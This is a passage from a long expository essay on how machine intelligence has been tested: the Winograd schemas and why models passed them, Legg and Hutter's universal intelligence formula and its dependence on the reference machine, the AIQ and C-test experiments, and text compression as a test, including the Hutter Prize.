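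Training on similar questions explains more. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in February 2011 that engineers would find "clever tricks" for this one type of sentence without making progress on understanding. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues changed the training, the test questions and the scoring to remove unfair advantages, and accuracy fell significantly. But they concentrated on models trained for the task, and GPT-3 scored 88.3% without such training.

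GPT-3 may instead have benefited from contamination, since the schemas had been online for years and could have appeared in its training data. But some of the specially trained systems scored 89% on a version of the challenge whose test questions came from previously unreleased schemas. Models could therefore do well without practice on similar questions or without having seen the test questions, but neither result shows that they could do well without both advantages. GPT-4's 87.5% on WinoGrande comes closer to showing this, because OpenAI estimated that under 1% of a sample of the questions had appeared in its training data, although GPT-4 may have practised on similar ones.

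The post-mortem's most important explanation is that the task never required general common sense. The designers had assumed that a machine would need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, because people use it to do so. Kocijan and colleagues now call this a mistake. A model might have learned to use the fact that large objects don't fit in small containers to choose a noun, but be unable to use it for anything else. Models that chose the right noun often could not pick the correct explanation for their choice. The schemas also covered a limited range of subjects. Only one was about what people believe about other people's beliefs, and almost none were about crafts or farming.

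Browning and LeCun (2023) go further in *Language, Common Sense, and the Winograd Schema Challenge*, arguing that the schemas test only linguistic competence and that we are unlikely to learn much about common sense from any test in language. This seems too strong. A written test cannot show that a robot could pack a suitcase, but a model that gives people good advice on packing one must have some of the relevant knowledge.

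### The case that the models had learned common sense

The opposite conclusion is that the models passed because they had acquired much of the relevant knowledge. A model that captures the fact that big things don't fit in small containers predicts text better, because a lot of writing mentions or relies on such facts. Levesque and colleagues had not required machines to acquire knowledge in any particular way. If statistical methods turned out to work better, they wrote, "so be it".

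Kocijan and colleagues concede part of this case. They think it possible, "perhaps even likely", that language models would also solve schemas on subjects the collection doesn't cover. If so, the limited range of subjects was a weakness of the test but doesn't explain why the models passed.

The two conclusions may be right about different systems. After training on WinoGrande, RoBERTa could do little except choose between two candidates, whereas GPT-3 could attempt many other tasks. Yet RoBERTa scored 90.1% on the original schemas and GPT-3 scored 88.3%. Because the narrower system scored higher, the test cannot support the sufficiency claim, even if GPT-3 did have a fair amount of common sense.

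### Rewritten sentences

A model that understands a sentence should give the same answer to a reworded version. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) tested this by rewriting WinoGrande sentences so that the missing noun came at the end. They also rewrote a sample of 100 original schemas. The table gives accuracy in percent and the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) in billions for some of the models they tested.

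| Model | WinoGrande | WinoGrande, rewritten | Original schemas | Original schemas, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7) | 69 | 58 | 86 | 54 |
| Llama 2 (13) | 72 | 62 | 83 | 63 |
| Llama 2 (70) | 78 | 70 | 88 | 66 |
| Gemma 2 (9) | 74 | 68 | 86 | 58 |
| OPT (66) | 69 | 58 | 82 | 58 |

Memorised questions explain little of the fall in accuracy on WinoGrande. Gevers and colleagues found only 22 of the 1,267 questions in training data used for the first Llama models, and those models did not do significantly better on the 22 than on the rest. The training data of the Pythia models contained none of the questions, and their accuracy fell too. Memorisation may matter more for the original schemas, where accuracy falls much further, because one public collection of training text contains 58% of those schemas.

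The fall may not show that the models had relied on the original wording, because the rewriting also changed the scoring. Since nothing follows the noun in a rewritten sentence, the score depends on the probability of the noun, and a model may give a noun a higher probability because it is common or short. Gevers and colleagues consider this way of scoring the better measure and suggest that it could explain the fall. Scoring can have a large effect. The developers of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reported 83.7% on WinoGrande, whereas Gevers and colleagues got 66% for it before rewriting any sentences.

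Comparing models of different sizes is more informative, because the scoring stays the same. On the rewritten WinoGrande questions, Llama 2's accuracy rose from 58% with 7 billion parameters to 70% with 70 billion. If larger models had only become better at exploiting the original wording, their accuracy on the rewritten questions should have stayed near 50%, as Pythia's did. The larger Llama models had apparently learned something that also worked on the rewritten questions, though they still scored well below humans.

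All of these models date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than the leading models of 2026. Better evidence about current models comes from the kinds of test that Kocijan and colleagues recommended instead of schemas, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. Models now do both routinely, which favours the view that training on text can supply much of the common sense that the schemas were meant to test.

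It is less clear how reliably models apply it. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, corrected errors in fifteen benchmarks and found that leading models of the time still failed some elementary math word problems, which wrong answer keys had helped to hide. WinoGrande also has faulty questions. Gevers and colleagues discarded 82 of its 1,267, so if a model gets 6% of the full set wrong, it may be making real mistakes or the questions may be at fault.

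New schemas would test current models more fairly. Davis wrote 60 more in 2015 but had not published them when the post-mortem appeared. Giving credit only when a model answers both sentences of a pair correctly would also lower the expected score for guessing from 50% to 25%. A program that ignored the changed word would then score zero.

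## Universal intelligence: a formula for performance in all computable environments

The designers of the Winograd schemas tested one narrow skill and had to argue that it required common sense. Legg and Hutter avoided this kind of argument by including every task they could define in their measure, universal intelligence. They surveyed about 70 informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into their own, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Universal intelligence expresses this definition as a formula.

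### Agents, environments and rewards

The agent and its environment take turns. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. The agent gets a reward if it guesses correctly, and it sees how the coins landed either way. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a capable agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

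Rewards replace instructions because a tester can't assume that the agent understands language. The agent has to work out the goal from what earns a reward, much as a dog does in training. Nearly any task fits this format if somebody can decide how to reward it.

Which agent has the higher total reward can depend on when the rewards are added up. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 rounds the second is ahead, by 936 to about 900. To avoid picking a cut-off, Legg and Hutter admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, however long the interaction lasts, so an agent's expected total reward in each environment is between 0 and 1. Some of these environments give rewards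 early, which favours fast learners, and others give them late, which favours patient ones.

### Weighting the environments

The formula covers every such environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simpler environments, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests already rely on this principle. When asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people say 10, although 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4 and then 58 for k = 5.

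The complexity *K* of an environment is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Every extra bit halves the weight. The universal intelligence of an agent, written Υ (the Greek capital upsilon), is

Υ(agent) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(agent, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments μ, and *V* is the agent's expected total reward in each.

An example with three environments shows how the sum works. It compares a learner that does reasonably well in simple environments with a specialist that performs perfectly in one complicated environment.

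| Environment | Complexity in bits | Weight | Learner's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 5 | 1/32 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| C | 10 | 1/1024 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The learner scores 0.8/4 + 0.6/32 + 0.1/1024, or about 0.219. The specialist scores about 0.029, and its perfect result in C contributes only 0.001 of that. Legg and Hutter made the same point by comparing Deep Blue with a very basic program that records which action has earned the best reward after each observation and usually repeats it. The basic program would have the higher universal intelligence, because Deep Blue would miss even trivial regularities in anything other than chess.

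AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter defined in 2000, gets the highest possible score. At every step, it considers all the environments consistent with its experience so far and gives the simpler ones more weight. It then chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI because it depends on *K*, so it serves only as an upper limit.

### How little a realistic environment counts

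The weighting that penalises the specialist also gives very little weight to most tasks that people care about. A program that simulated an office or a laboratory, with its staff, documents and equipment, would surely need more than 1,000 bits, the length of 125 typed characters. At 1,000 bits the weight is already about 10^−301. Learning to do an office job perfectly would therefore raise an agent's score less than an immeasurably small improvement at guessing coin flips.

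Complex environments count for more as a group, because there are so many of them. But very few of them resemble human settings such as an office, so their combined weight adds little to the score of an agent whose strengths are in human affairs.

Legg and Hutter could reply that high scores in simple environments require flexible learning, which should also help in complex ones. They did expect an agent with a very high Υ to do reasonably well in many complex environments. That is plausible for an agent like AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, but much less certain for a language model, which is useful in large part because of what it has learned from human writing. That knowledge adds almost nothing to its score. The formula also separates capable systems poorly, because two systems that do very well in all the simple environments will have nearly identical scores even if only one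 can do office work.

Legg and Hutter recognised that a complex environment need not be difficult. An elaborate simulated world that always gives the maximum reward is easy, because an agent can succeed by doing nothing. They weighted environments by complexity anyway because they wanted to reward agents for using Occam's razor well, and the razor concerns how simple an explanation is.

Some economists and decision theorists reject that choice. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decision makers across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Critics still have to propose other weights. Because there are infinitely many environments, the weights can add up to a finite total only if nearly all of them are tiny, so no scheme can give every environment a large weight. Which environments should get the large weights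 remains an open question, and simplicity is only one possible criterion.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Veness (2011) give an example in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. If the reference machine were Lisp, a programming language built around lists, environments that are easy to describe with lists would have shorter programs and therefore more weight. Prolog, a language for logical rules, would favour environments with a logical structure.

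Mathematicians usually regard this as a minor problem for Kolmogorov complexity. With a translator, any general-purpose language can run programs written in another, so changing the language changes *K* by at most the translator's length. A difference of a few hundred bits hardly matters for a very long string. In Legg and Hutter's formula, however, *K* is an exponent, so 10 extra bits reduce an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

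Suppose the three environments above are described in a language that has a short built-in command for C but no convenient way to describe A, so that the complexities of A, B and C become 10, 5 and 2. The learner's score falls to about 0.045 and the specialist's rises to about 0.253. The measure now ranks the specialist as more intelligent, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that using a different reference machine could rank agents differently. They suggested using only simple machines, and expected the choice to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. The simple agents in their paper kept roughly the same order under natural choices of machine. They admitted that nobody had found an elegant way to single out one machine.

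Eight years later Hutter helped to prove that the problem was much worse. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, start with any behaviour that a computer can carry out, such as doing nothing. They then construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent sticks to that behaviour and pays zero forever once it does anything else. Finally, they choose a reference machine that gives this environment about half of the total weight. Three results follow:

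- For any computable behaviour, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes.
- An AIXI that uses a badly chosen reference machine can score almost as low as possible on the ordinary scale.
- An AIXI that uses the ordinary machine can score almost zero on a scale based on a badly chosen one, while other agents score almost 1.

Leike and Hutter conclude that the intelligence score is "entirely subjective". The problem arises because an agent has to act as well as predict. A program that only predicts sees what happens next regardless of its prediction, so the evidence eventually corrects a bad starting assumption. But an agent that expects disaster if it departs from its routine never departs from it, so it never learns that it was wrong.

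These are proofs that bad machines exist, and Leike and Hutter call the ones they constructed unnatural. Nobody would choose such a machine by accident, but it is hard to state a rule that excludes them all. One could require that a new machine run the original machine's programs with only a short translator. A machine that brings a chosen behaviour within about a thousandth of the maximum score would pass, because its translator needs only 10 bits. The translator in the other direction can also be short if the favoured behaviour is simple, such as doing nothing. Somebody would also have to choose the original machine used for comparison.

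In their 2007 scorecard, Legg and Hutter gave universal intelligence a "yes" for being objective. That rating is hard to defend after the 2015 proofs. The formula itself involves no subjective judgment, but a person has to choose the reference machine, and that choice can determine how agents rank.

### The C-test and the anytime test

Hernández-Orallo's C-test, which he and Neus Minaya-Collado published in 1998, is older than the formula and simpler. One of its letter sequences is

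a, a, z, c, y, e, x, _

The answer is g. The sequence interleaves two others: one runs backwards from a (a, z, y, x), and the other skips every second letter (a, c, e, g). Its complexity is 12, compared with 9 for a, d, g, j.

These numbers come from a measure that the mathematician Leonid Levin proposed in 1973. It adds a program's length in bits to the logarithm of its running time:

*Kt* = length + log₂(running time)

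Because slow programs count as complex, a search for the best program can stop once the remaining candidates would take too long. This makes *Kt* computable, though it takes a lot of computation. Legg and Veness report that finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program for the C-test meant running more than two trillion programs.

Hernández-Orallo also required each item to have only one reasonable answer. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) gives a, b, b, c, c as an example of a bad item. The next letter is c if the rule is to write the first letter once, the second twice and the third three times. It is d if every letter after the first appears twice. The two rules are about equally simple, so the item is unusable. Legg and Hutter pointed out that this requirement also makes the test less sensitive to the reference machine, because the right answer is simpler than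 its rivals by a clear margin. This is an advantage over their own formula, but they objected that success in the world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) set out to add the missing interaction. Their anytime test places an agent in a series of environments, which become more complex after good results and simpler after bad ones. A tester can stop at any moment and get a score, which is more accurate the longer the test has run. They intended the same procedure to work for animals, people and machines, however fast or slow they are. They also proposed that an agent acting at random should score zero, an idea that Legg and Veness adopted.

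### AIQ: environments from random programs

Legg and Veness's Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) is the most direct attempt to estimate Υ. They took BF, a minimal programming language with eight commands, and added one that writes a random symbol. A computer generates each program by drawing commands at random until it draws the symbol that ends the program. Each additional bit halves the chance of drawing a particular program, so simple environments appear more often and the experimenter doesn't need to calculate weights. An agent's AIQ is its average reward over a large sample of these programs.

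Each program then acts as an environment. It reads the agent's latest actions, runs, and outputs an observation and a reward between −100 and +100. In the standard setting, the agent chooses among five actions and observes one of five symbols. Legg and Veness discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 steps to respond, since there is no general way to tell whether a slow program will ever finish. They also ran every program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that random behaviour would average zero.

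They tested six agents, each on up to 10,000 sampled programs and for as many as 100,000 rounds per program. Their ranking at 100,000 rounds, from lowest to highest, was the one they had expected:

1. Random chooses actions at random.
2. Freq usually repeats the action with the best average reward and ignores the observations.
3. Q(0) is the basic form of Q-learning, a method from 1989. It keeps a table of how much future reward to expect from each action in each situation, and adjusts the entries after every reward.
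4. Q(λ) also gives credit to actions from several rounds earlier.
5. HLQ(λ) adjusts its own learning rate as well.
6. MC-AIXI is a computable approximation of AIXI, with a more detailed model of the environment and some ability to plan ahead.

MC-AIXI learned slowly and did comparatively badly in short runs. Giving it more computing time for planning consistently raised its score.

This is encouraging but weak evidence that AIQ measures intelligence. Several of these agents are refinements of earlier ones, so many different tests would probably rank them in a similar order. The sampled environments were also strange, and an agent can score well on AIQ without being tested in any environment that a person would recognise as a task. Legg and Veness read some of the programs and found that those with fewer than about five symbols were dull, while they could not understand many of those with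 about 30.

Ondřej Vadinský of the University of Economics in Prague repeated the experiment. According to the slides for his 2016 talk, *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, his scores for the four agents from Freq to HLQ(λ) differed from the originals by at most 1.4 points, and the agents ranked in the same order in the standard setting. MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher than in the original at 1,000 rounds and 4.3 points lower at 100,000, but Vadinský didn't know which settings Legg and Veness had used for it.

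An agent's AIQ score depends heavily on its settings. Vadinský tried 840 versions of MC-AIXI, which averaged about 48 points at 100,000 rounds. The worst group of settings averaged 27 and the best 52, a larger difference than he found between the overall results of different agents. An agent may therefore have a low AIQ because the experimenter didn't search for good settings.

Legg and Veness had reported that their results hardly changed when they gave the agents 2, 10 or 20 actions instead of 5, but Vadinský found that the order of the agents changed. Every agent's score except Freq's fell as the number of actions rose, and MC-AIXI's fell most. He suggested that the agents may have been too finely tuned to the five-action version. In the published replication, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), Vadinský calls the test reliable overall but dependent on its reference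 machine and settings. The reference-machine problem therefore also arises in practice, even when no one has built a machine to cause it.

In a survey, Vadinský (2018) nevertheless considered AIQ the most suitable practical test of machine intelligence available. Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, used it to compare Q-learning with two deep reinforcement learning methods. OpenAI had used one of these, proximal policy optimisation, in training early versions of ChatGPT. The deep learning agents were slower to start, but with enough training all three methods reached comparable maximum scores.

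Vadinský and Zeman take this as a sign that the test is useful, but it also points to a serious weakness. Deep networks are valuable mainly because they can handle rich observations, such as images and text, that no table would be large enough to cover. AIQ's standard observation is one symbol out of five. In such an environment, a method from 1989 can perform about as well as one that has helped to train some of the most capable systems in the world, so the test fails to detect much of the progress made between the two.

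### People against Q-learning

In 2007, Legg and Hutter thought that people might have less universal intelligence than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in handling information from human senses. They said only experiments could settle the matter.

Javier Insa-Cabrera and his colleagues ran such experiments in 2011. In one paper, he, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo gave a version of the anytime test to Q-learning alone. In another, they and other colleagues gave people and Q-learning the same test.

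Legg and Veness describe the environments as having three, six or nine states, connected at random. The good and bad rewards moved from state to state along a fixed random path. The experimenters estimated each environment's complexity by compressing a description of it with gzip, a common file-compression program. The people did no better than Q-learning.

This kind of Q-learning can't read, plan a journey or explain what it is doing. A test on which people score no higher than Q-learning can't support a sufficiency claim, because a program can match human performance on it and be useless for almost everything else people do. Such a test is also a poor way to rank systems by general ability, since any abilities that people have and Q-learning lacks didn't affect the result.

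Legg and Veness blame the environments. They suspect that algorithms are better suited than people to simple random patterns, and they object that the experimenters didn't sample from all possible programs, as Υ requires. The small number of states may also have mattered. An environment with at most nine states offers little to understand, and a program that remembers every reward has an advantage over a person who forgets some.

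That defence works better for Υ than for AIQ. Legg and Veness sampled environments from a general programming language, but they couldn't understand the resulting environments by reading the code, and there is no obvious reason to expect people to do well in them. Including all computable programs makes the sample more faithful to the formula, but may make it less like the world in which human intelligence is useful.

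One can also accept the result and conclude that people aren't very intelligent in the formula's sense. This is consistent, and Legg and Hutter had left room for it. But then Υ doesn't measure what most people wanted from a test of general intelligence, which was whether a machine could do the great variety of things that people do. Legg and Hutter claimed their measure was valid because they had formalised the ordinary meaning of intelligence step by step. If the formula gives a small table of numbers as high a score as a person, at least one of those steps was wrong, most likely the weighting.

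### Language models and the new C-test

Nobody appears to have published an AIQ score for a language model. The closest recent work is Hernández-Orallo's C-test ONE, a new version of the C-test released in October 2026. He tested twelve language models and used other language models as reference machines.

In this version, a program is a description in English, such as "the first letter of each chemical element", which produces H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N. A small language model carries out the description. Its cost depends on how predictable the wording is, so that common phrases are cheap and odd ones are expensive. The difficulty of an item is the lowest value of

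−log₂ *P*(description | visible terms) + log₂(number of tokens)

over the descriptions that lead the reference model to continue the sequence correctly. *P* is the probability that the reference model gives to the description after reading the visible terms, and tokens are the pieces of text that it processes in working out the answer. If the reference model continues the sequence correctly without any description, the first part is zero.

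The method can produce questions that are too hard for the best models, even though the reference model is weak. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and cheap model, wrote 151 patterns, and checks removed those that gave inconsistent sequences or allowed a rival answer of similar complexity. The main reference model, Qwen3-14B, then had to continue each remaining sequence with a hint, and succeeded on 51. The test-takers got no hint and had to give the next five terms.

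Success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. For the ten models that appear on both scales, ability on this one correlated at 0.76 with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many other benchmarks. These results are much better than those AIQ has produced, and they come from systems that differ greatly in ability.

Hernández-Orallo repeated the analysis with two other reference models. For six of the twelve test-takers, the table gives the difficulty, in bits, at which the estimated success rate falls to one third.

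| Model taking the test | Reference: Qwen3-14B | Reference: Qwen3-8B | Reference: Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 190 | 283 | 178 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 171 | 244 | 162 |
| GPT-5 nano | 131 | 219 | 131 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 105 | 153 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94 | 160 | 125 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11 | 33 | 9 |

The order is mostly stable across the three reference models, but Claude Haiku 4.5 is ahead of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with one and behind it with the other two. The numbers shift much more, partly because the reference models could confirm different sets of items. Qwen3-8B confirmed only 32 items, the hardest at 190 bits, so the larger numbers in its column are extrapolations.

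Language models are a sensible choice of reference machine if the aim is to measure abilities that matter to people, because human writing determines which descriptions are simple for these models. But using them means giving up one of Legg and Hutter's main goals, a measure independent of any culture or species. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that his items are in English and dominated by Western culture.

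The theory behind the difficulty scale may also deserve less credit than the results suggest. Leaving out the running time barely changes the correlation, which becomes −0.78. A measure of the visible terms alone, which reflects only how long and unusual the sequence looks, has a correlation of −0.68. Much of what makes an item hard can therefore be estimated without knowing the pattern.

C-test ONE still has room for higher scores. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, its hardest item is at 380 bits, twice the level at which GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated success rate drops to one third, although few items are in that range. But the test consists entirely of sequences, so Legg and Hutter's complaint about spectators still applies. A model also needs to solve complex items to get a high score on the C-test, while complex environments add almost nothing to Υ.

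### The formula as a definition

Legg and Hutter insisted that they had written a definition, not a test. They compared it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which requires that the sequence contain no regularity. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, so statisticians check for many common ones. Defining randomness as passing those checks would be a mistake, because somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter argued that researchers should likewise define intelligence as cleanly as possible and accept that every practical test will fall short of the definition.

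This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can compute Υ, but not to the complaint about reference machines. The choice of machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent, whereas it doesn't affect whether an infinite sequence is random, because a fixed difference in program length makes no difference in the long run. Leike and Hutter therefore describe AIXI as a relative theory, meaning it has a definite meaning only after somebody has chosen a machine.

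Researchers have continued to use the definition and its mathematics. François Chollet drew on the same theory for ARC, his 2019 collection of abstract puzzles, but Hernández-Orallo notes that the test itself does not use the formalism. Designers made most of the puzzles by hand and judged their difficulty by how well people did on them.

Researchers disagree about whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction from which Hutter developed AIXI. It considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that they do, and *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that they do not. The question is closely related to the use of text compression as a test. Answering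 it would reveal little about a model's universal intelligence, because Solomonoff induction only predicts, while Υ depends on how well an agent acts. A good predictor can still choose badly or fail to explore.

The informal definition behind the formula has held up better than the weights. Developers now want agents that can pursue many different goals, learn from feedback and work in unfamiliar settings, and evaluators try to measure this. Evaluators choose the tasks and their weights by judgment, for instance by how common or valuable a task is, and they have to defend those choices. Legg and Hutter hoped that mathematics could make the choice for them, but someone still has to choose the reference machine that determines the weights, which is a less visible form of the same judgment.

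## Text compression as a test of knowledge and reasoning

Eight years before Legg and Hutter published their formula, Matthew Mahoney, a doctoral student at the Florida Institute of Technology, proposed a test that needs only a file of English text. A program compresses the text and must later reproduce it exactly, and it scores better if the compressed version is smaller.

Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, argued that compressing text well takes knowledge of the world. A machine that answers "What are roses?" in a Turing test seems to need the same knowledge as one that predicts the missing word in "Roses are ___". A program that predicts such words well can store the text in less space, so the size of the compressed file indicates how much knowledge the program contains, without relying on a judge's opinion.

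### How prediction becomes compression

Suppose a program reads a text one character at a time and, before each character, gives every possible next character a probability. If it gave the character that actually comes next a probability *p*, storing that character costs

−log₂ *p* bits

A character takes 0 bits to encode if the program gave it a probability of 1, 1 bit if the probability was 1/2, and 2 bits if it was 1/4. If the four characters of a short text had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, the text takes 1 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 4 bits, or 1 bit per character. An ordinary text file uses 8 bits per character.

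A method called arithmetic coding comes very close to this number of binary digits in practice. The program starts with the line from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first characters in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual character, divides that part among the possible second characters, and so on. In the example, the final part has a length of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/16, so a four-digit binary number is enough to identify it. To recover the text, the decoder runs the same predictor and checks at each step which character's part contains the stored number.

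Language models are trained to minimise the same quantity. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that the loss developers try to reduce in pretraining is the average of −log₂ *p* over the training text. A pretrained model is therefore a text compressor, although hardly anyone uses one to compress files.

Turning a compressor into a predictor is harder than the reverse. Suppose a file begins with digits that look random and ends with the key that generated them. A compressor that reads the whole file first can store just the key, but a program that reads from left to right cannot predict the digits. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) proves that a compressor yields an equally good predictor if it meets a condition called monotonicity. This condition cannot be dropped if one-way functions exist. Much of cryptography depends on such functions, which are easy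 to compute but hard to reverse. None of this affects Mahoney's test, because the best text compressors work by predicting.

### A stricter standard than the Turing test

Mahoney also argued that optimal compression is harder than passing the Turing test. Suppose people complete "Roses are" with "red" 70% of the time and with "beautiful" 30% of the time, and the judge knows this. A real person's answer surprises the judge by 0.88 bits on average. A machine that always says "red" surprises the judge by only 0.51 bits, so a judge who chooses the less surprising witness will choose the machine. This may partly explain why judges chose GPT-4.5 over real people so often.

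A program compresses text to the smallest average size only when its probabilities match those of human writers. If writers complete a phrase with "red" 70% of the time and "beautiful" 30%, a program that uses those probabilities needs an average of 0.88 bits per completion. A program that gives "red" 90% and "beautiful" 10% needs 1.10 bits, and one that rules out "beautiful" cannot store it at all.

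In Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, the claim is that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test. A program that knew the probability of every possible text could work out how likely a person is to give a certain answer:

P(answer | question) = P(question followed by answer) / P(question)

It could then draw answers at random with these probabilities. Language models generate text in much this way, one piece at a time. Mahoney therefore described the basic operation of a chatbot about two decades before good chatbots existed.

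Programs in 1999 fell far short of this ideal. Experiments in which people guessed the next character of a story had put the information content of English, written with only 26 letters and a space, at no more than 1.3 bits per character. Mahoney ran seven compression programs on *Alice in Wonderland* and *Far from the Madding Crowd*, and the best needed 1.86 and 1.94 bits per character, respectively. He then swapped letters within words, pairs of words, or pairs of phrases. The output of the better compressors grew more than that of the others, which suggests that the better ones had been using the grammar and some of the meaning of the text.

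Mahoney expected the gap to close with relatively little data. *Ph.D. Dissertation Status*, a page about his research, estimates that a solution would take between 10⁸ and 10¹⁰ characters of training text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 10¹² characters, but its results were still often poor. The estimate was closer to the amount of language a person encounters than to the amount a neural network needed.

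### The Hutter Prize

In 2006 Marcus Hutter launched the Hutter Prize, which offered money from a €50,000 fund for better compression of the first 100 million bytes of English Wikipedia. In 2020 he increased both the text and the fund tenfold, to a billion bytes and €500,000. An entrant who beats the record by at least 1% receives a share of the fund equal to the percentage improvement.

Under the rules of the Hutter Prize, the size of the decompressor counts towards the total. Otherwise, an entrant could store all of Wikipedia in the decompressor and submit an empty file. The programs may use at most 10 gigabytes of memory and must finish within about 50 hours on one of Hutter's test laptops. They may not use a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip on which developers train neural networks.

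In April 2026, the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* listed a record of 110,793,128 bytes, or 0.89 bits per character. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll had set it in September 2024 with fx2-cmix, which combines the predictions of many small statistical models. They won €7,950 for a 1.59% improvement. A newer submission, *cmix-obias*, builds on their program.

Entrants passed the supposed human level long ago. In 2007, after Alexander Rhatushnyak reached 1.319 bits per character on the smaller file, Baldrson wrote in the Slashdot post *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold* that the next winner would probably match human performance. Rhatushnyak's next winning entry reached 1.278 in 2009 but was no closer to general intelligence than his previous one.

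The threshold of 1.3 bits per character was never suitable for this file. It came from stories in a reduced alphabet, while the Wikipedia extract includes repetitive formatting codes, links and lists that a program can predict without understanding them. It was also only the upper limit of Shannon's range for the information in English, which went down to 0.6. Mahoney's scale could still rank programs, but it had no defensible pass mark.

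The prize has been a misleading measure of progress in AI. Between July 2019 and September 2024, the record compressed size of the larger file fell by only 5%, from 116.7 to 110.8 million bytes. Over roughly the same period, language models went from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, to systems that wrote software.

The rules also allow entrants to tune a program to this one file, even if it fails on all others. In *The Hutter Prize*, a talk on the contest, Fraser (2026) suspects that recent entries are overfitted to the extract and asks whether the better ones have learned grammar, meaning or "just formatting".

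Mahoney runs a related contest on the same file without the limits on computation. The figures below include the decompressor. Most come from the March 2026 ranking in Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*. The exceptions are fx2-cmix, for which the table gives the prize's own figure, and tufazip, which appeared later that year.

| Program | How it predicts | Total size (million bytes) | Within the prize's limits? |
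|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | refers back to repeated strings | 322.6 | yes |
| fx2-cmix | many small models combined | 110.8 | yes |
| cmix | many small models combined | 108.2 | no |
| nncp | Transformer | 107.3 | no |
| tufazip | Transformer | 105.4 | no |

*tufazip* (He, 2026) describes a Transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, with 163 million parameters that keeps learning as it compresses text. The decoder starts from the same small initial model and learns in exactly the same way from the text it has recovered, so the file doesn't have to contain the finished network. Compression and decompression each take about a week on two powerful GPUs, according to *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026). By November 2026, about a dozen programs that combine a neural network with other methods had done better.

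### The objections of 2007

Legg and Hutter doubted text compression as a test partly because a very good compressor might never become a general AI. They were right about the Hutter Prize winners. Nobody has turned fx2-cmix, one of those winners, into an assistant, and it would probably produce little of use if given a question to continue.

They were too pessimistic about text prediction as a training objective. GPT-3 acquired its range of abilities just by predicting text. It differed from the prize entries mainly in scale, with thousands of times as much text to learn from and far more computing power. Later models, however, also needed instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

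A little evidence suggests that compression can produce some reasoning even without a large collection of text. According to ARC Prize, which runs contests based on Chollet's abstract puzzles, a system called CompressARC searches for a short description of each puzzle and trains only on that puzzle. It solved between 20% and 34% of the original puzzles but only about 4% of the harder second set.

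Legg and Hutter also doubted that a child's knowledge would help much in compressing an encyclopedia. A small child knows that cups fall when dropped and that people cry when they are hurt, but encyclopedias seldom mention either. A machine as intelligent as the child could therefore score about as badly as a simple program, which is a serious fault in a test that should measure progress from the earliest stages.

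This objection still holds for the prize's file. It matters less for language models because developers train them on novels, recipes and arguments between strangers as well as encyclopedias, and everyday knowledge helps predict all of these. Language models also didn't develop in the order the objection assumes. They could recite facts about obscure battles while making mistakes about objects that any child has handled, so nobody had to use the test to grade a machine with only a child's abilities.

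### Compression and benchmark scores

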